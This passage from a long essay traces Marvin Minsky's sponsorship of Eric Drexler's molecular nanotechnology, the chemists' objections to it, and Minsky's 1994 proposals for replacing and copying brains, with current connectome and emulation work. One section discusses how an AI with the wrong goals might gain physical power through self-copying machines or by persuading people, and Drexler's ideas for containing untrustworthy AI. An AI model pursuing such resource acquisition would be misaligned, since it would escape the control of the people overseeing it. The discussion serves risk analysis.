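Vinge's story contains a remedy of sorts. Erythrina tells Pollack that she is becoming what he had been afraid of, and that he could probably still stop her. He lets her continue because he trusts her, and is thankful that she got there before the Mailman. Minsky never considered whether it would be safer to make a superhuman mind out of a trusted person than to write one from scratch. His views on self-deception give reason to doubt that it would be, since the larger Erythrina would presumably start with the same mixed and half-understood wishes as the original, and would have far more power to act on them.

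## Sponsoring Eric Drexler and nanotechnology, 1977–1992

By the time the afterword appeared, Minsky had spent several years encouraging Eric Drexler, an engineer at MIT who wanted to build machines out of individual molecules. Such machines might one day supply the hardware for copying a brain, and might also give a computer with the wrong goals a way to act on the physical world. Minsky wrote the foreword to Drexler's first book and supervised his doctorate. According to Drexler, they also discussed how to manage AI systems that people could not trust, around 1990.

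### How Drexler came to Minsky

Drexler was born in Oakland, California, in 1955 and arrived at MIT in the early 1970s worried about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that predicted trouble if population and industry kept growing on a finite planet. One way around this was to get materials from space. He sought out Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who was designing space colonies, and joined NASA summer studies on them in 1975 and 1976. His 1979 master's thesis was a design for a solar sail.

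By then Drexler had become interested in molecular technology. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) dated both his study of it and his worries about AI to about 1977. In 1979 he came across a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman asked whether there was a physical way to synthesise any chemical substance. In his first paper on the subject, published in 1981, Drexler suggested that engineers start by designing new proteins, since cells already use proteins as machinery.

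When Drexler and Minsky met is unclear. In his 1986 foreword, reprinted in Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Minsky praised him for having exposed his ideas "for many years" to sceptics and dreamers around MIT, so they had probably known each other for some time. Minsky was a good person to approach because he had wanted to build tiny machines himself. In *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995), he recalled planning a miniature machine shop with two friends in college. Each shop would build another a tenth of its size. He reckoned that at a decade per step, they would reach the scale of atoms in about eighty years. In 1955 he also developed an electrically controlled manipulator that could write a name in letters less than a thousandth of a millimetre in size. He did not think of making it sensitive enough to detect single atoms, and so, he wrote, "foolishly failed to invent the Atomic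 Force Microscope".

Drexler started the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group to discuss his ideas, and Minsky advised it. Peterson, then married to Drexler, called the group the forerunner of the Foresight Institute. The couple founded the institute in Palo Alto, California, in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*.

Drexler still had no doctorate, and MIT had no obvious place for nanotechnology, which involved chemistry, physics, mechanical engineering and computing. The department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve his plan of study, so he took the degree through the Media Lab, where Minsky was by then a professor. The lab's academic section, Media Arts and Sciences, belonged to the School of Architecture and Planning. That is presumably why MIT's library catalogued his 487-page thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to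 computation* (Drexler, 1991), under the Department of Architecture.

Minsky advised Drexler's thesis and chaired the committee, whose other members are not listed in MIT's catalogue entry. Without him Drexler might never have got an MIT doctorate in nanotechnology, but the degree is weak evidence that chemists at MIT accepted the proposal. Minsky was modest about his part, joking that he had signed Drexler's thesis, but that if he had tried to write one himself, Drexler "would not have signed mine".

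### What an assembler would do

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, from every direction. Chemists choose ingredients, temperatures and catalysts that make the reaction they want much more likely than the others, but they do not steer each molecule. Drexler proposed to do exactly that:

1. A tool picks up a small reactive molecule and holds it at its tip.
2. A mechanical arm moves the tip to a chosen place on the object under construction.
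3. The arm presses the molecule against that place until a bond forms, and the tool lets go.
4. The tool picks up another molecule, and the arm moves on to the next place.

Drexler called this mechanosynthesis. It requires an arm steady enough to hit the right place, and it requires keeping stray molecules away from the object, since they would react with it too.

Heat makes a molecular arm hard to keep still. At room temperature, its tip vibrates by a noticeable fraction of an atom's width. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *s*, the standard deviation of the tip's position in any one direction is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. According to the Foresight Institute's *1989*, Drexler outlined an assembler in October 1989 with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 nanometres. At room temperature, that requires a stiffness of about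 2.6 newtons per metre.

Suppose that neighbouring places on the object are 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip misses if it strays more than 0.125 nanometres to either side. With a standard deviation of 0.04 nanometres, it misses about once in 560 attempts, which is far too often for a product with billions of atoms. An arm four times as stiff has half the standard deviation and misses about once in 2.4 billion attempts. This is why stiff materials such as diamond were important in Drexler's designs. The calculation covers only where the tip goes. Most of the later argument was about whether the right reaction happens when it gets there.

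Assemblers would also have to make more assemblers. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and one arm placing a million atoms a second would need over a billion years to place them all. But if an assembler could copy itself in a thousand seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be 68 billion assemblers after ten hours. They would need enough raw material and energy, and a way to follow a common plan.

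Drexler later gave up the tiny self-copying machines because he decided they were needlessly complicated. His 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which grew out of the thesis and a course he had taught at Stanford, describes a factory instead. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that none of the specialised devices in such a factory can copy itself, but together they can make every part of another factory. According to the Foresight Institute's *Part I*, such a factory would be about the size of a microwave oven and would turn pure industrial chemicals into products of diamond and sapphire.

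The factory removes one danger, since a machine that runs on purified chemicals cannot feed itself in a forest, but factories could still multiply rapidly. Drexler estimated in 2006 that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If each factory made another every five hours, the owners of the first would have more than a million tonnes of factories in under six days, provided they could supply the materials and power.

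The thesis applied all this to computers as well as to manufacturing, as Drexler said in its title and abstract. His best-known design, rod logic, uses sliding molecular rods instead of electronics. Each rod has two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. Small knobs on the rods can block each other, so a rod that crosses two others can move only if neither blocks it. This makes a simple logic gate, and enough of these gates can carry out any computation.

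Minsky liked the scheme because it resembled a computer that some of his students had built from Tinkertoy, a construction toy of wooden rods and spools. Electrical circuits would be faster, but electrons can tunnel to places where the designer does not want them, while strongly bonded atoms mostly stay in place. If a design had a fault, you could look for it in a larger model.

In a 1993 forecast recorded by Elon University, Drexler wrote that computing devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, when a million supercomputers like those of 1993 would fit in a pocket. In 2015 chip makers were still using silicon transistors, which were tens of atoms across at their narrowest.

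### The foreword to *Engines of Creation*

Minsky called the book "enormously original" and its thinking "technically sound". He began the foreword by explaining why books that predict future technology usually fail. Citing Arthur C. Clarke, he argued that nobody can predict technology in detail more than about fifty years ahead, because anyone who could foresee it that clearly would probably find a way to build it sooner. He thought social changes were just as hard to predict. He therefore considered long forecasts unreliable, and compared them to a tall, slender tower of reasoning.

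Minsky thought Drexler had strengthened his argument by starting from well-established science, giving several reasons for each important conclusion before going on to the next, and listening to critics and sometimes changing his mind.

The second of these can make a big difference. A forecast with five steps, each resting on one argument that has an 80 per cent chance of being right, has a 33 per cent chance of being right overall. With two such independent arguments for each step, either of which would be enough, each step has a 96 per cent chance and the forecast has about 82 per cent. But the arguments have to be independent. Those that assume a machine can reliably carry out a chosen reaction by pushing molecules together will all fail if it can't. Nearly everything in the book that involved assemblers depended on that assumption, so Minsky probably gave Drexler too much credit here.

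The rest of the foreword describes what people could do once they could stack atoms. They could make stronger and lighter materials, better spacecraft, and devices that travel along capillaries to repair cells, and they could build intelligent machines from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel. Minsky thought recent inventions had changed life less than people supposed. Television had made less difference than radio, and aeroplanes less than railways and cars. He thought nanotechnology could matter more than replacing sticks and stones with metals and cements, or harnessing electricity. He could find only two earlier inventions to compare with artificial intelligence, language and writing.

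Minsky mentioned "peace or war" among the book's concerns and said it would help people think about "what we might become", but he did not go into the dangers. His introduction was cheerful for a book with a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", and for a man who had written two years earlier about machines putting their goals ahead of ours.

### Minsky's reply to the sceptics

In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, a talk printed in 1995, Minsky defended nanotechnology against colleagues. He said that both he and Drexler had "had problems with the academic establishment", and that many otherwise excellent colleagues had told them quantum uncertainty would make it impossible to know where the atoms were.

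Minsky answered that quantum mechanics makes matter dependable. If electrons circled a nucleus as planets circle the sun, atoms passing one another would disturb each other's orbits, and some atoms would soon break up. In quantum theory, an atom stays in the same state until it jumps to another, so a molecule can keep its shape for billions of years. Minsky called this "Quantum Certainty". He added that Drexler had calculated the uncertainties, and that at ordinary temperatures heat usually mattered more than quantum effects, though even heat was usually not a serious problem. In the rod-logic computers, the biggest problem was damage from cosmic rays if there were no spare parts.

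Minsky answers this poor objection well by explaining why a molecular machine could last once built. But stable atoms do not guarantee that a mechanical arm can make them bond in the right pattern, so a chemist could accept everything he said about quantum states and still doubt that the arm would work.

His other argument was that living cells are full of microscopic machinery. "Most arguments against nanotechnology are arguments against life itself," he said. Cells do refute the claim that molecular machines are impossible or cannot reproduce. But they are much weaker evidence that Drexler's plan would work, because he wanted to build with diamond, away from water, using mechanical arms. Cells make their parts in water, mostly out of soft materials, and rely on molecules bumping into each other.

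The talk also suggests why Minsky found the proposal so attractive. He had loved construction toys as a child because the parts fitted exactly. When he worked in wood, he forgot to allow for the width of the saw, and the errors added up. With Tinkertoy, a good plan worked, so if something failed, the plan was wrong. He said the same was true of mathematics, programming and molecules, and that nanotechnology took him back to "building things in a perfect world".

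When someone asked Minsky whether people would become a new form of life, he said yes, and complained about the limits of human memory and the poor design of the heart. He talked about moving minds into better brains, then stopped, for fear of "scaring away the potential nanotechnology research sponsors" in the room. Another questioner asked about hackers, and Minsky replied that there were "glorious prospects" and "dreadful prospects", and that society would have to stay open enough to catch malicious people before they did too much harm. He said this would be hard and might mean giving up privacy. His answer was about people misusing the technology, and he did not mention his 1984 warning about machines.

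### The chemists' objections

Drexler's supporters were often computer scientists, while his critics were mostly chemists, physicists and materials scientists. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes his lunchtime speech at a Foresight conference in November 1998. About 300 people had registered, and the keynote speaker was Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on manipulating atoms. Drexler started by saying that his mentor, Minsky, "advocated rudeness as a means of promoting scientific progress". He then attacked his critics and said he had yet to find one whose technical arguments stood up.

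The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists learned more about making things at that scale. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and a director of Foresight, thought computer scientists were comfortable with assemblers because "you can do it on a computer". He meant this as a point in their favour, but it also suggests a reason for doubt. Chemists spend much of their time dealing with molecules that don't behave as intended, a problem that doesn't arise with the parts in a simulation or in Minsky's construction sets.

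Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, made the most detailed objections. He had attended two Foresight conferences, and he told MIT Technology Review that Drexler's books had had "a tremendous effect on the field". In September 2001, however, he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. The same issue carried an article in which Drexler (2001), in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, predicted that they would transform manufacturing. Smalley had two objections:

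- **Fat fingers.** When a bond forms, the atoms around it matter as well as the two that join. To control the reaction, a machine would have to hold all of them at once. Its fingers would themselves consist of atoms, and there would not be room for enough of them.
- **Sticky fingers.** A finger that can hold an atom has to bond to it, and may then be unable to let go.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. An assembler would bring two molecules together in the right position, and their own structure would determine how they reacted. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already control chemistry without gripping every atom.

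In a published exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley argued that if assemblers were like enzymes, they would need water and could not make the many materials that cannot be made in water. He asked what would guide the reaction if they were not like enzymes, because he did not believe that just pushing two molecules together would be enough. Drexler pointed to evidence that enzymes can work in other solvents, and said that his factories would not use enzymes anyway.

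Drexler won the argument about fingers, because a ribosome is a clear counterexample to any general claim that molecular machines need to grip each atom. But Smalley's later question was fair and needed an answer for particular reactions. A designer has to show that each reaction produces the intended bond nearly every time and that the tool detaches cleanly. Calculations can make this plausible, but settling it requires experiments.

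Drexler believed the dispute had more to do with public relations than with chemistry. In *Engines* he had described what was later called grey goo, a mass of runaway replicators that consume everything around them, and he complained that films and games treated it as all there was to nanotechnology. Scientists who worked on coatings and particles did not want to answer for it. When the United States launched its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, he wrote, the organisers avoided mentioning molecular manufacturing. He may be partly right, but Whitesides had given scientific reasons for doubt two years before the programme started.

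In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the proposal. It found that one could calculate the error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems in theory, but could not confidently predict what they would achieve in practice. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. Drexler welcomed this as the first informed judgement in twenty years. The committee's judgement was more favourable than Smalley's, but far more cautious than Minsky's verdict that the thinking was technically sound.

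### Where molecular manufacturing stands

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or one of Drexler's factories. In 1997 the software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex to make an assembler. The company began with much larger micro-machines and later split into several businesses.

Other parts of the programme have gone better. By 2006, Drexler noted, researchers could design a new protein in weeks, and could design and make a DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day. Chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for artificial molecular machines, and David Baker shared the 2024 prize for designing proteins by computer. Drexler had wanted to start with designed proteins in 1981. Smalley also thought this kind of machinery was possible, so its success does not settle the argument about building in diamond.

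In 2026, the Foresight Institute wrote that the world had caught up with one part of the original vision, building and observing machines at the molecular scale. It said the other part, molecular machines that build more machines, "remains the frontier". Drexler has gone back to tools for designers. In October 2024, he and his collaborators released MSEP.one, free software for designing and editing molecular machines.

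### From nanotechnology to AI safety

*Engines of Creation* includes a chapter called "Thinking Machines", and in a later chapter, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler discussed such machines alongside replicators as threats to human survival. He had good reason to treat them together, because an AI system that can do engineering could design assemblers much faster than people could, and assemblers could then build far better computers for it to run on.

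This filled a gap in the 1984 afterword, where Minsky had said little about how a program with the wrong goals would get the means to pursue them. A program that controlled self-copying machinery might not need people to run factories, mines and power stations, as a program in an ordinary computer does. But this argument is only as strong as the case that such machines, called assemblers, are possible. Without them, a hostile program would have to use robots or persuade people to work for it.

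The Foresight Institute gave people a place to discuss both subjects. Its first conference brought together about 150 researchers in Palo Alto on 27–29 October 1989, after a recent earthquake forced the organisers to move it from Stanford. A DuPont scientist presented a newly designed protein, and an IBM researcher showed how to pin single molecules to a surface. Merkle spoke about controlling systems that copy themselves, and others discussed whether society would use the technology wisely. Bill Joy, head of research at Sun Microsystems, asked what anyone would do with a trillion processors. In 2000 he published a widely read essay in *Wired* arguing that some research on robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology was too dangerous to pursue. Writers on AI risk came to Foresight's later meetings, and Minsky took part in an exchange on the subject at one of them, also in 2000.

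Drexler and Minsky had discussed it in private about a decade earlier. Drexler recalled outlining some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems while Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that even a chess-playing machine might have a use for all the resources in the universe, and suggested that Drexler write up his ideas. "Procrastination ensued," Drexler wrote. He told the story again in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), and called the delay "decades of procrastination on something important".

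These are one man's memories of a conversation 25 years earlier, but there is no obvious reason to doubt them, and he first published them while Minsky was still alive. Minsky appears more interested in remedies here than in the afterword. In this account, Drexler brought the strategies, and Minsky contributed one sharp example and some encouragement.

Drexler finally started writing after he gave a talk in December 2014 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. A colleague there asked him for a summary, which became the 2015 report. Drexler considered a difficult case, in which AI can rapidly improve itself, nobody understands its inner workings, companies are determined to use it, and no complete solution to the problem of control is ready. His general idea was to keep the ability to learn separate from knowledge of the world. An infant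 can learn any language without already knowing one, and a very capable learning system could likewise start out knowing very little. People would teach each copy one speciality, limit what it remembered between tasks, and combine the specialists when a job needed several of them. A system that excelled at designing aircraft but knew nothing about politics would be poorly placed to plan a takeover.

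Drexler pointed out two weaknesses himself. It can be very hard to judge what a system might infer from what people do teach it, and safe components may add up to a risky whole. Minsky's theory of the mind makes the second worry more serious. If simple processes can add up to a human mind, which has goals and makes plans, narrow specialists might add up to an AI system that does the same.

In a much longer report for the same institute, published in 2019, Drexler questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own aims. He had outlined the argument in the 2018 talk. He said that AI systems come out of research and development, and mostly perform particular tasks with limited time and resources. As AI automates more of that research, developers could produce a growing range of services, which might together cover everything people can do. He called this "comprehensive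 AI services". As an example of a system that could be superhuman at its job without being an agent, he described a translation system that knows a huge amount about history, chemistry and human motives but only turns text in one language into text in another.

Some services would need agents, such as self-driving cars, but Drexler expected people to give them limited tasks and keep the large decisions for themselves. An audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with competence at everything would be more useful, and so more competitive. Drexler answered that "competence at everything" was a collection of separate tasks, and doubted that it made sense to train one system for all of them. Developers have since done something close to that, training general-purpose models on very broad data and letting them work as agents on long tasks. But they also use those models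 to automate more and more of their own research, as Drexler had expected.

His main worry had also shifted. Asked whether large technology companies could be trusted to align their AI, he said he was more concerned about whether the companies themselves were aligned with general goals. This was closer to Minsky's answer about hackers than to the afterword, because the danger came from people who knew what they wanted and had very capable machines to help them get it.

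## The 1994 essay: how to replace a brain

In October 1994, Minsky published his fullest account of what people might do with machines like Drexler's. "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" began on page 108 of *Scientific American* (Vol 271 Issue 4), in an issue that opened with the physicist Steven Weinberg on life in the universe and then covered the history of the cosmos and the origin of the Earth's elements. The editors printed an answer under the title: "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains using nanotechnology."

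Minsky also put the essay online "with some minor revisions". One difference bears on his earlier warnings. In print, he wrote that we must always "maintain control over those things (such as ourselves)" that might be able to reproduce, while online he called only for care in "dealing with" them. Either Minsky softened the sentence afterwards or a magazine editor had made it stronger.

In the practical half of the essay, Minsky argues that biology cannot give people very long lives, so they will have to replace their organs one by one, and eventually their brains.

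### Why bodies wear out

Minsky took his lifespan figures from Roy Walford, a pathologist who studied ageing. The average human life lasted about 22 years in ancient Rome, 50 in developed countries in 1900 and 75 by the 1990s. But the survival curve for each period seemed to end sharply near 115 years, and Minsky concluded that centuries of better health care had not changed the maximum lifespan.

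Jeanne Calment, born in France in February 1875, had already passed it. She was 119 when the essay came out and died in 1997 at 122. A few researchers have disputed her identity, but Sarah Knauss in the United States and Kane Tanaka in Japan later reached 119.

A survival curve can also end sharply even if there is no fixed limit to lifespan. Suppose half of all people over 110 die each year, which is roughly what demographers find. Of a thousand people who reach 110, about 31 will reach 115 and one will reach 120. On a graph this looks like a fixed limit, but the record would rise slowly as more people reached 110. A weaker form of Minsky's point still holds, since the average lifespan has more than tripled since Rome, while Calment exceeded his ceiling by about 6 per cent, which is far short of a lifespan of five hundred years.

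Minsky blamed natural selection for the short human lifespan. Genes spread fastest in families that breed early. If a woman and her female descendants each have two daughters at 20, the generation born after 120 years has 64 women, compared with 16 if they each wait until 30. Selection does little to favor genes that keep adults alive after their young can manage alone. Minsky thought humans and elephants were partial exceptions because their young learn so much from their elders.

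He also suggested that selection might favour offspring who do not have to compete with living parents, so that genes which cause death could build up. His example was an octopus that stops eating after it spawns, but lives twice as long if a certain gland is removed. Most biologists prefer a simpler explanation for animals like us. Hunger, predators and disease kill most wild animals before they are old, so selection hardly acts on what their genes do later. If that is right, ageing in people is a large number of separate faults, and removing a single gland would not prevent it.

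Minsky said that every cell runs thousands of chemical processes that sometimes go wrong at random, and that the body's correction methods each deal with one type of mistake. To repair larger damage, a body would need a catalogue of which kinds of cell belong where, and genes don't contain one. Computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them. He thought animals could not evolve anything similar, because error correction would stop mutation and their descendants would be unable to adapt.

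This last step is wrong. Offspring inherit only the mutations in eggs and sperm, so an animal could repair its liver and skin perfectly and still have descendants who vary. A more likely reason is that repair uses up food that could go into reproduction.

Minsky was also too quick to use the lifespans of living animals to rule out biology as a way to extend human life. He wrote that humans appear to be the longest-lived warm-blooded animals, but in 1999 biologists studied the eye of a bowhead whale and estimated that the whale had lived for more than 200 years. Nobody knows how to give a person a whale's lifespan, and Minsky was sensibly cautious about such engineering. He guessed that a hundred or so genes explain why we live almost twice as long as chimpanzees, but pointed out that changing another hundred might not gain us another century.

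His argument shows at most that the body cannot repair itself for ever, not that people must replace it, because somebody could keep the missing catalogue outside the body. Eight years earlier, in his foreword to Drexler's book, Minsky had described tiny devices that would travel along capillaries and repair cells. If those worked, people could stay biological for as long as they liked. Minsky preferred replacement mostly because he wanted better brains as well as longer lives.

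### Swapping organs and mending brains

Minsky wrote that "hearts are merely clever pumps," muscles are motors, bones are beams and the digestive system is a chemical reactor. Anything that does the same job can replace them, and surgeons were already replacing some of these parts routinely. But Minsky ruled out a brain transplant because part of a brain's job is to hold what one particular person has learned.

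Minsky thought surgeons might still replace worn-out pieces of a brain with cultured fetal cells. The new tissue would lack the knowledge stored in the old tissue, but he thought the rest of the brain could retrain it, because the brain probably stores each fragment of knowledge in several places and in different forms.

How well this works depends on how many regions surgeons replace at once. Suppose a brain has a hundred regions and stores each fragment in three of them, chosen at random. If surgeons replace ten regions at once, fewer than one fragment in a thousand loses all three copies. If they replace fifty at once, they destroy 12 per cent of what the person knows. Replacing one region at a time loses nothing, provided that each new region learns its share before the next operation.

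The weak point is Minsky's assumption that the brain keeps several copies. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found very little evidence that brains contain duplicate sets of nerve cells. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in one part of the visual field, with no spare circuit to take over. Later in the essay, Minsky himself mentioned similar cases, such as an injury that takes away the names of animals. Memories may be spread more widely across the brain than eyesight, but some losses would be permanent.

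He had already written about a repair of this kind in *The Turing Option* (1992), a novel with the science-fiction writer Harry Harrison. Its hero, Brian Delaney, invents an artificial intelligence, but thieves raid his laboratory, steal the work and shoot him in the head. A surgeon, Erin Snaresbrook, reconnects the severed nerve fibres using a computer that she implants in his brain. She rebuilds his memories from childhood onwards but gets only as far as his early teens. Delaney can't remember the years in which he made his invention, so he has to make it again. He also learns to use the implanted computer by thinking.

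The novel is less optimistic about lost knowledge than the essay is, and Delaney loses his memory of ten years of his life. The novel also deals with a problem the essay leaves out. New tissue or a new chip is useless until somebody connects it to the right fibres, and a cut fibre has no marking to show what it was connected to.

### What a copy must preserve

Replacing the whole brain would require much more information. According to Minsky, we would have to know how each of its trillions of synapses (junctions between nerve cells) relates to the two cells it joins, and how it responds to the electric fields, hormones, neurotransmitters and nutrients around it. "Fortunately," he added, "we would not need to know every minute detail."

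Minsky reasoned that each system in a living thing has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on. If brains were sensitive to every detail, they would not work. So a copy should need "just enough of the function of each part" to reproduce that part's important effects on other parts.

An electronic device could replace a nerve cell that fires when its inputs add up to some threshold, if the device had the same effects on neighbouring cells. The molecules inside the nerve cell come and go all the time, and it affects its neighbours only through when it fires and what it releases. The device would also have to change with experience as the cell would have done, or it would gradually stop being a good substitute.

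The argument has a gap, because brains that tolerate small random changes might not tolerate a designer leaving out a whole class of detail. A brain can spare a few dopamine molecules, but people who lose most of the cells that make dopamine develop Parkinson's disease. The argument also depends on the word "important", and Minsky gave engineers that goal without saying what they should measure.

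Neuroscientists are now trying to find that out. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues argue that a wiring diagram is not enough to predict what a circuit does. Two synapses that look alike under an electron microscope can behave differently, and some synapses are silent. They propose stimulating pieces of tissue and recording the activity, then imaging the same tissue with the important molecules labelled, and training a machine-learning system on the results. Given images of new tissue, the system would estimate how strongly and how fast each synapse and cell responds.

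These estimates would "summarize the net effect of unresolved details" and would not have to match any particular molecule. Researchers would judge them by how well they predicted the tissue's behaviour. This is very close to Minsky's rule but adds a test. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where light goes in and nerve signals come out, and say that if the method fails even there, the programme fails. Nobody has yet collected enough paired data to try this.

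Zanichelli and colleagues also mention the finding that many different settings of a circuit's synapses and cells can produce the same activity. This supports Minsky's claim that most details don't matter. But a copier who matches the activity may have found the wrong settings, and two circuits that behave alike today may respond differently to a drug or a new experience. Zanichelli and colleagues describe which details a faithful copy needs as a central, unresolved question. The candidates include particular proteins, direct electrical junctions between cells, the chemicals that change the brain's overall state, and glia, the brain cells that are not neurons.

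### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems released a video of an animated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts eating. Millions of people saw posts about it, and many of them believed that the company had uploaded a fly. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems described a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

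1. Something in the virtual world, such as a drop of sugar on a leg, activates the matching sensory cells in a model of the brain.
2. The model works out which other cells fire. It has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the map of a real fly.
3. Software reads the activity of a few cells that would normally carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns it into commands such as turn, go faster or groom.
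4. A simulated body with 87 joints carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

The problem is in the last two steps. Eon slightly modified the walking controllers from an existing virtual fly body called NeuroMechFly. These were already trained to imitate how flies walk, so the brain model did not have to work out how to walk. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation and so had reason to want a success, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that a body like this can make almost any input look like behaviour, even random numbers. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to show that its cells fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

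Eon Systems conceded that signals from the visual system were "somewhat 'decorative'", since they barely affected the fly's behavior, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. The company cautioned against taking the result as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Whether this fly meets Minsky's rule depends on what counts as a part. If the whole brain is one part, its effects are the fly's movements, and the video looks fairly good. If each neuron is a part, every cell has to affect its neighbours correctly, and the video is almost no evidence of that. Minsky was writing about parts inside a brain, so his standard is much nearer to the foundation's. The model also hardly learns, so it cannot show whether copying preserves what an individual has learned. Losing that learning was Minsky's whole reason for refusing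 a transplant.

### Mapping a larger brain

Brain maps are improving fast. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes about 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in *Cell* as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Software did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

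The price depends largely on how much checking people have to do. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI methods have since cut the most important errors by a factor of ten or more, which brings the cost of checking down to about that of imaging.

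*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. The human figure is about $1.16 per neuron, compared with the roughly $100 per neuron that researchers recently paid for zebrafish larvae. The summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. It also suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade, at a cost of at most a few hundred million dollars per project.

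The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by 2025. Supercomputers have run simulations with nearly as many model neurons as a human brain has, but these tested the hardware and did not use any real person's wiring.

Some groups would rather start from recordings of living brains. In November 2026, Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model its scientists plan to train on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. A model can reproduce recordings accurately without working as the brain does, so it may be no more of a copy than a language model trained on someone's diary.

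### Assembling a trillion parts

Minsky's own numbers concerned how fast a brain could be built. He imagined a brain with a trillion components and a million machines that could each place a thousand components a second. Together they would place a billion a second and finish in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Later in the essay he estimated that a brain has a hundred trillion synapses. If each synapse counts as a component, the job would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

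The machines would come from Drexler's assemblers. If each assembler copied itself every week, a single one would become over a million after 20 weeks and over a billion after 30. Minsky's estimate of a billion "in less than a year" was therefore conservative.

Both building times assume that the components already exist. If the machines had to place single atoms, the job would be far larger, since a human brain contains about 1.4 × 10²⁶ of them. A million machines would need more than four billion years, about the age of the Earth. After a full year of doubling, though, there would be 4.5 × 10¹⁵ machines, which could place that many atoms in about one more year if they had the materials and power and did not get in each other's way.

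But learning enough about the brain to copy it was always likely to take longer than building the copy. Minsky granted that nobody could yet copy a brain part by part, adding in brackets "even with the necessary knowledge", and nearly everything neuroscientists have worked on since has been an effort to gain that knowledge.

### Two bits a second

How much does a person know? Minsky relied on Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed experiments on memory. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took tests. In none of the experiments did they learn and retain more than about two bits a second for any length of time. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

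At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day comes to 86,400 bits. Over a century, that adds up to about 3.2 billion bits, or 400 megabytes, which would have fitted on a compact disc.

Minsky's illustration was less careful. He put the complete works of Shakespeare at 130 million bits and concluded that a person would need at least four years to memorise them. But English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information. The works have about 880,000 words, which at five letters a word is 4.4 million bits. Memorising them at the same rate would take 51 days. Almost nobody could do that, so either two bits a second is too high for learning text by heart, or Landauer counted bits differently.

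Zheng and Meister estimated a higher rate, about 10 bits a second, for nearly everything people do. A fast typist produces ten characters a second at one bit each. In memory contests, the record-holder for binary digits learned 1,467 of them in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits a second. Memory champions learn faster than Landauer's subjects, but only in short bursts, and they have to remember what they learn for minutes rather than years. The two estimates are compatible and support Minsky's view that human learning is very slow. Zheng and Meister also agreed with him that there is little evidence for photographic memory.

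The slow rate is a reason to doubt, though not to rule out, another of Minsky's proposals, which was to add new devices to the brain through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins its two halves. Zheng and Meister considered Elon Musk's similar hopes for brain implants and predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he might as well use a telephone. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies to do fixed tasks. Minsky's electrodes would connect to signals inside the brain, and nobody has measured what a person could do with such a connection.

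More seriously, Landauer measured what people can recall, which is much less than what an engineer would have to copy. Zheng and Meister estimated that it takes about 5 bits to record the strength of one synapse. A wiring diagram must also record which two cells each synapse joins, and it takes 37 bits to pick out one cell among 86 billion. These are the resulting amounts:

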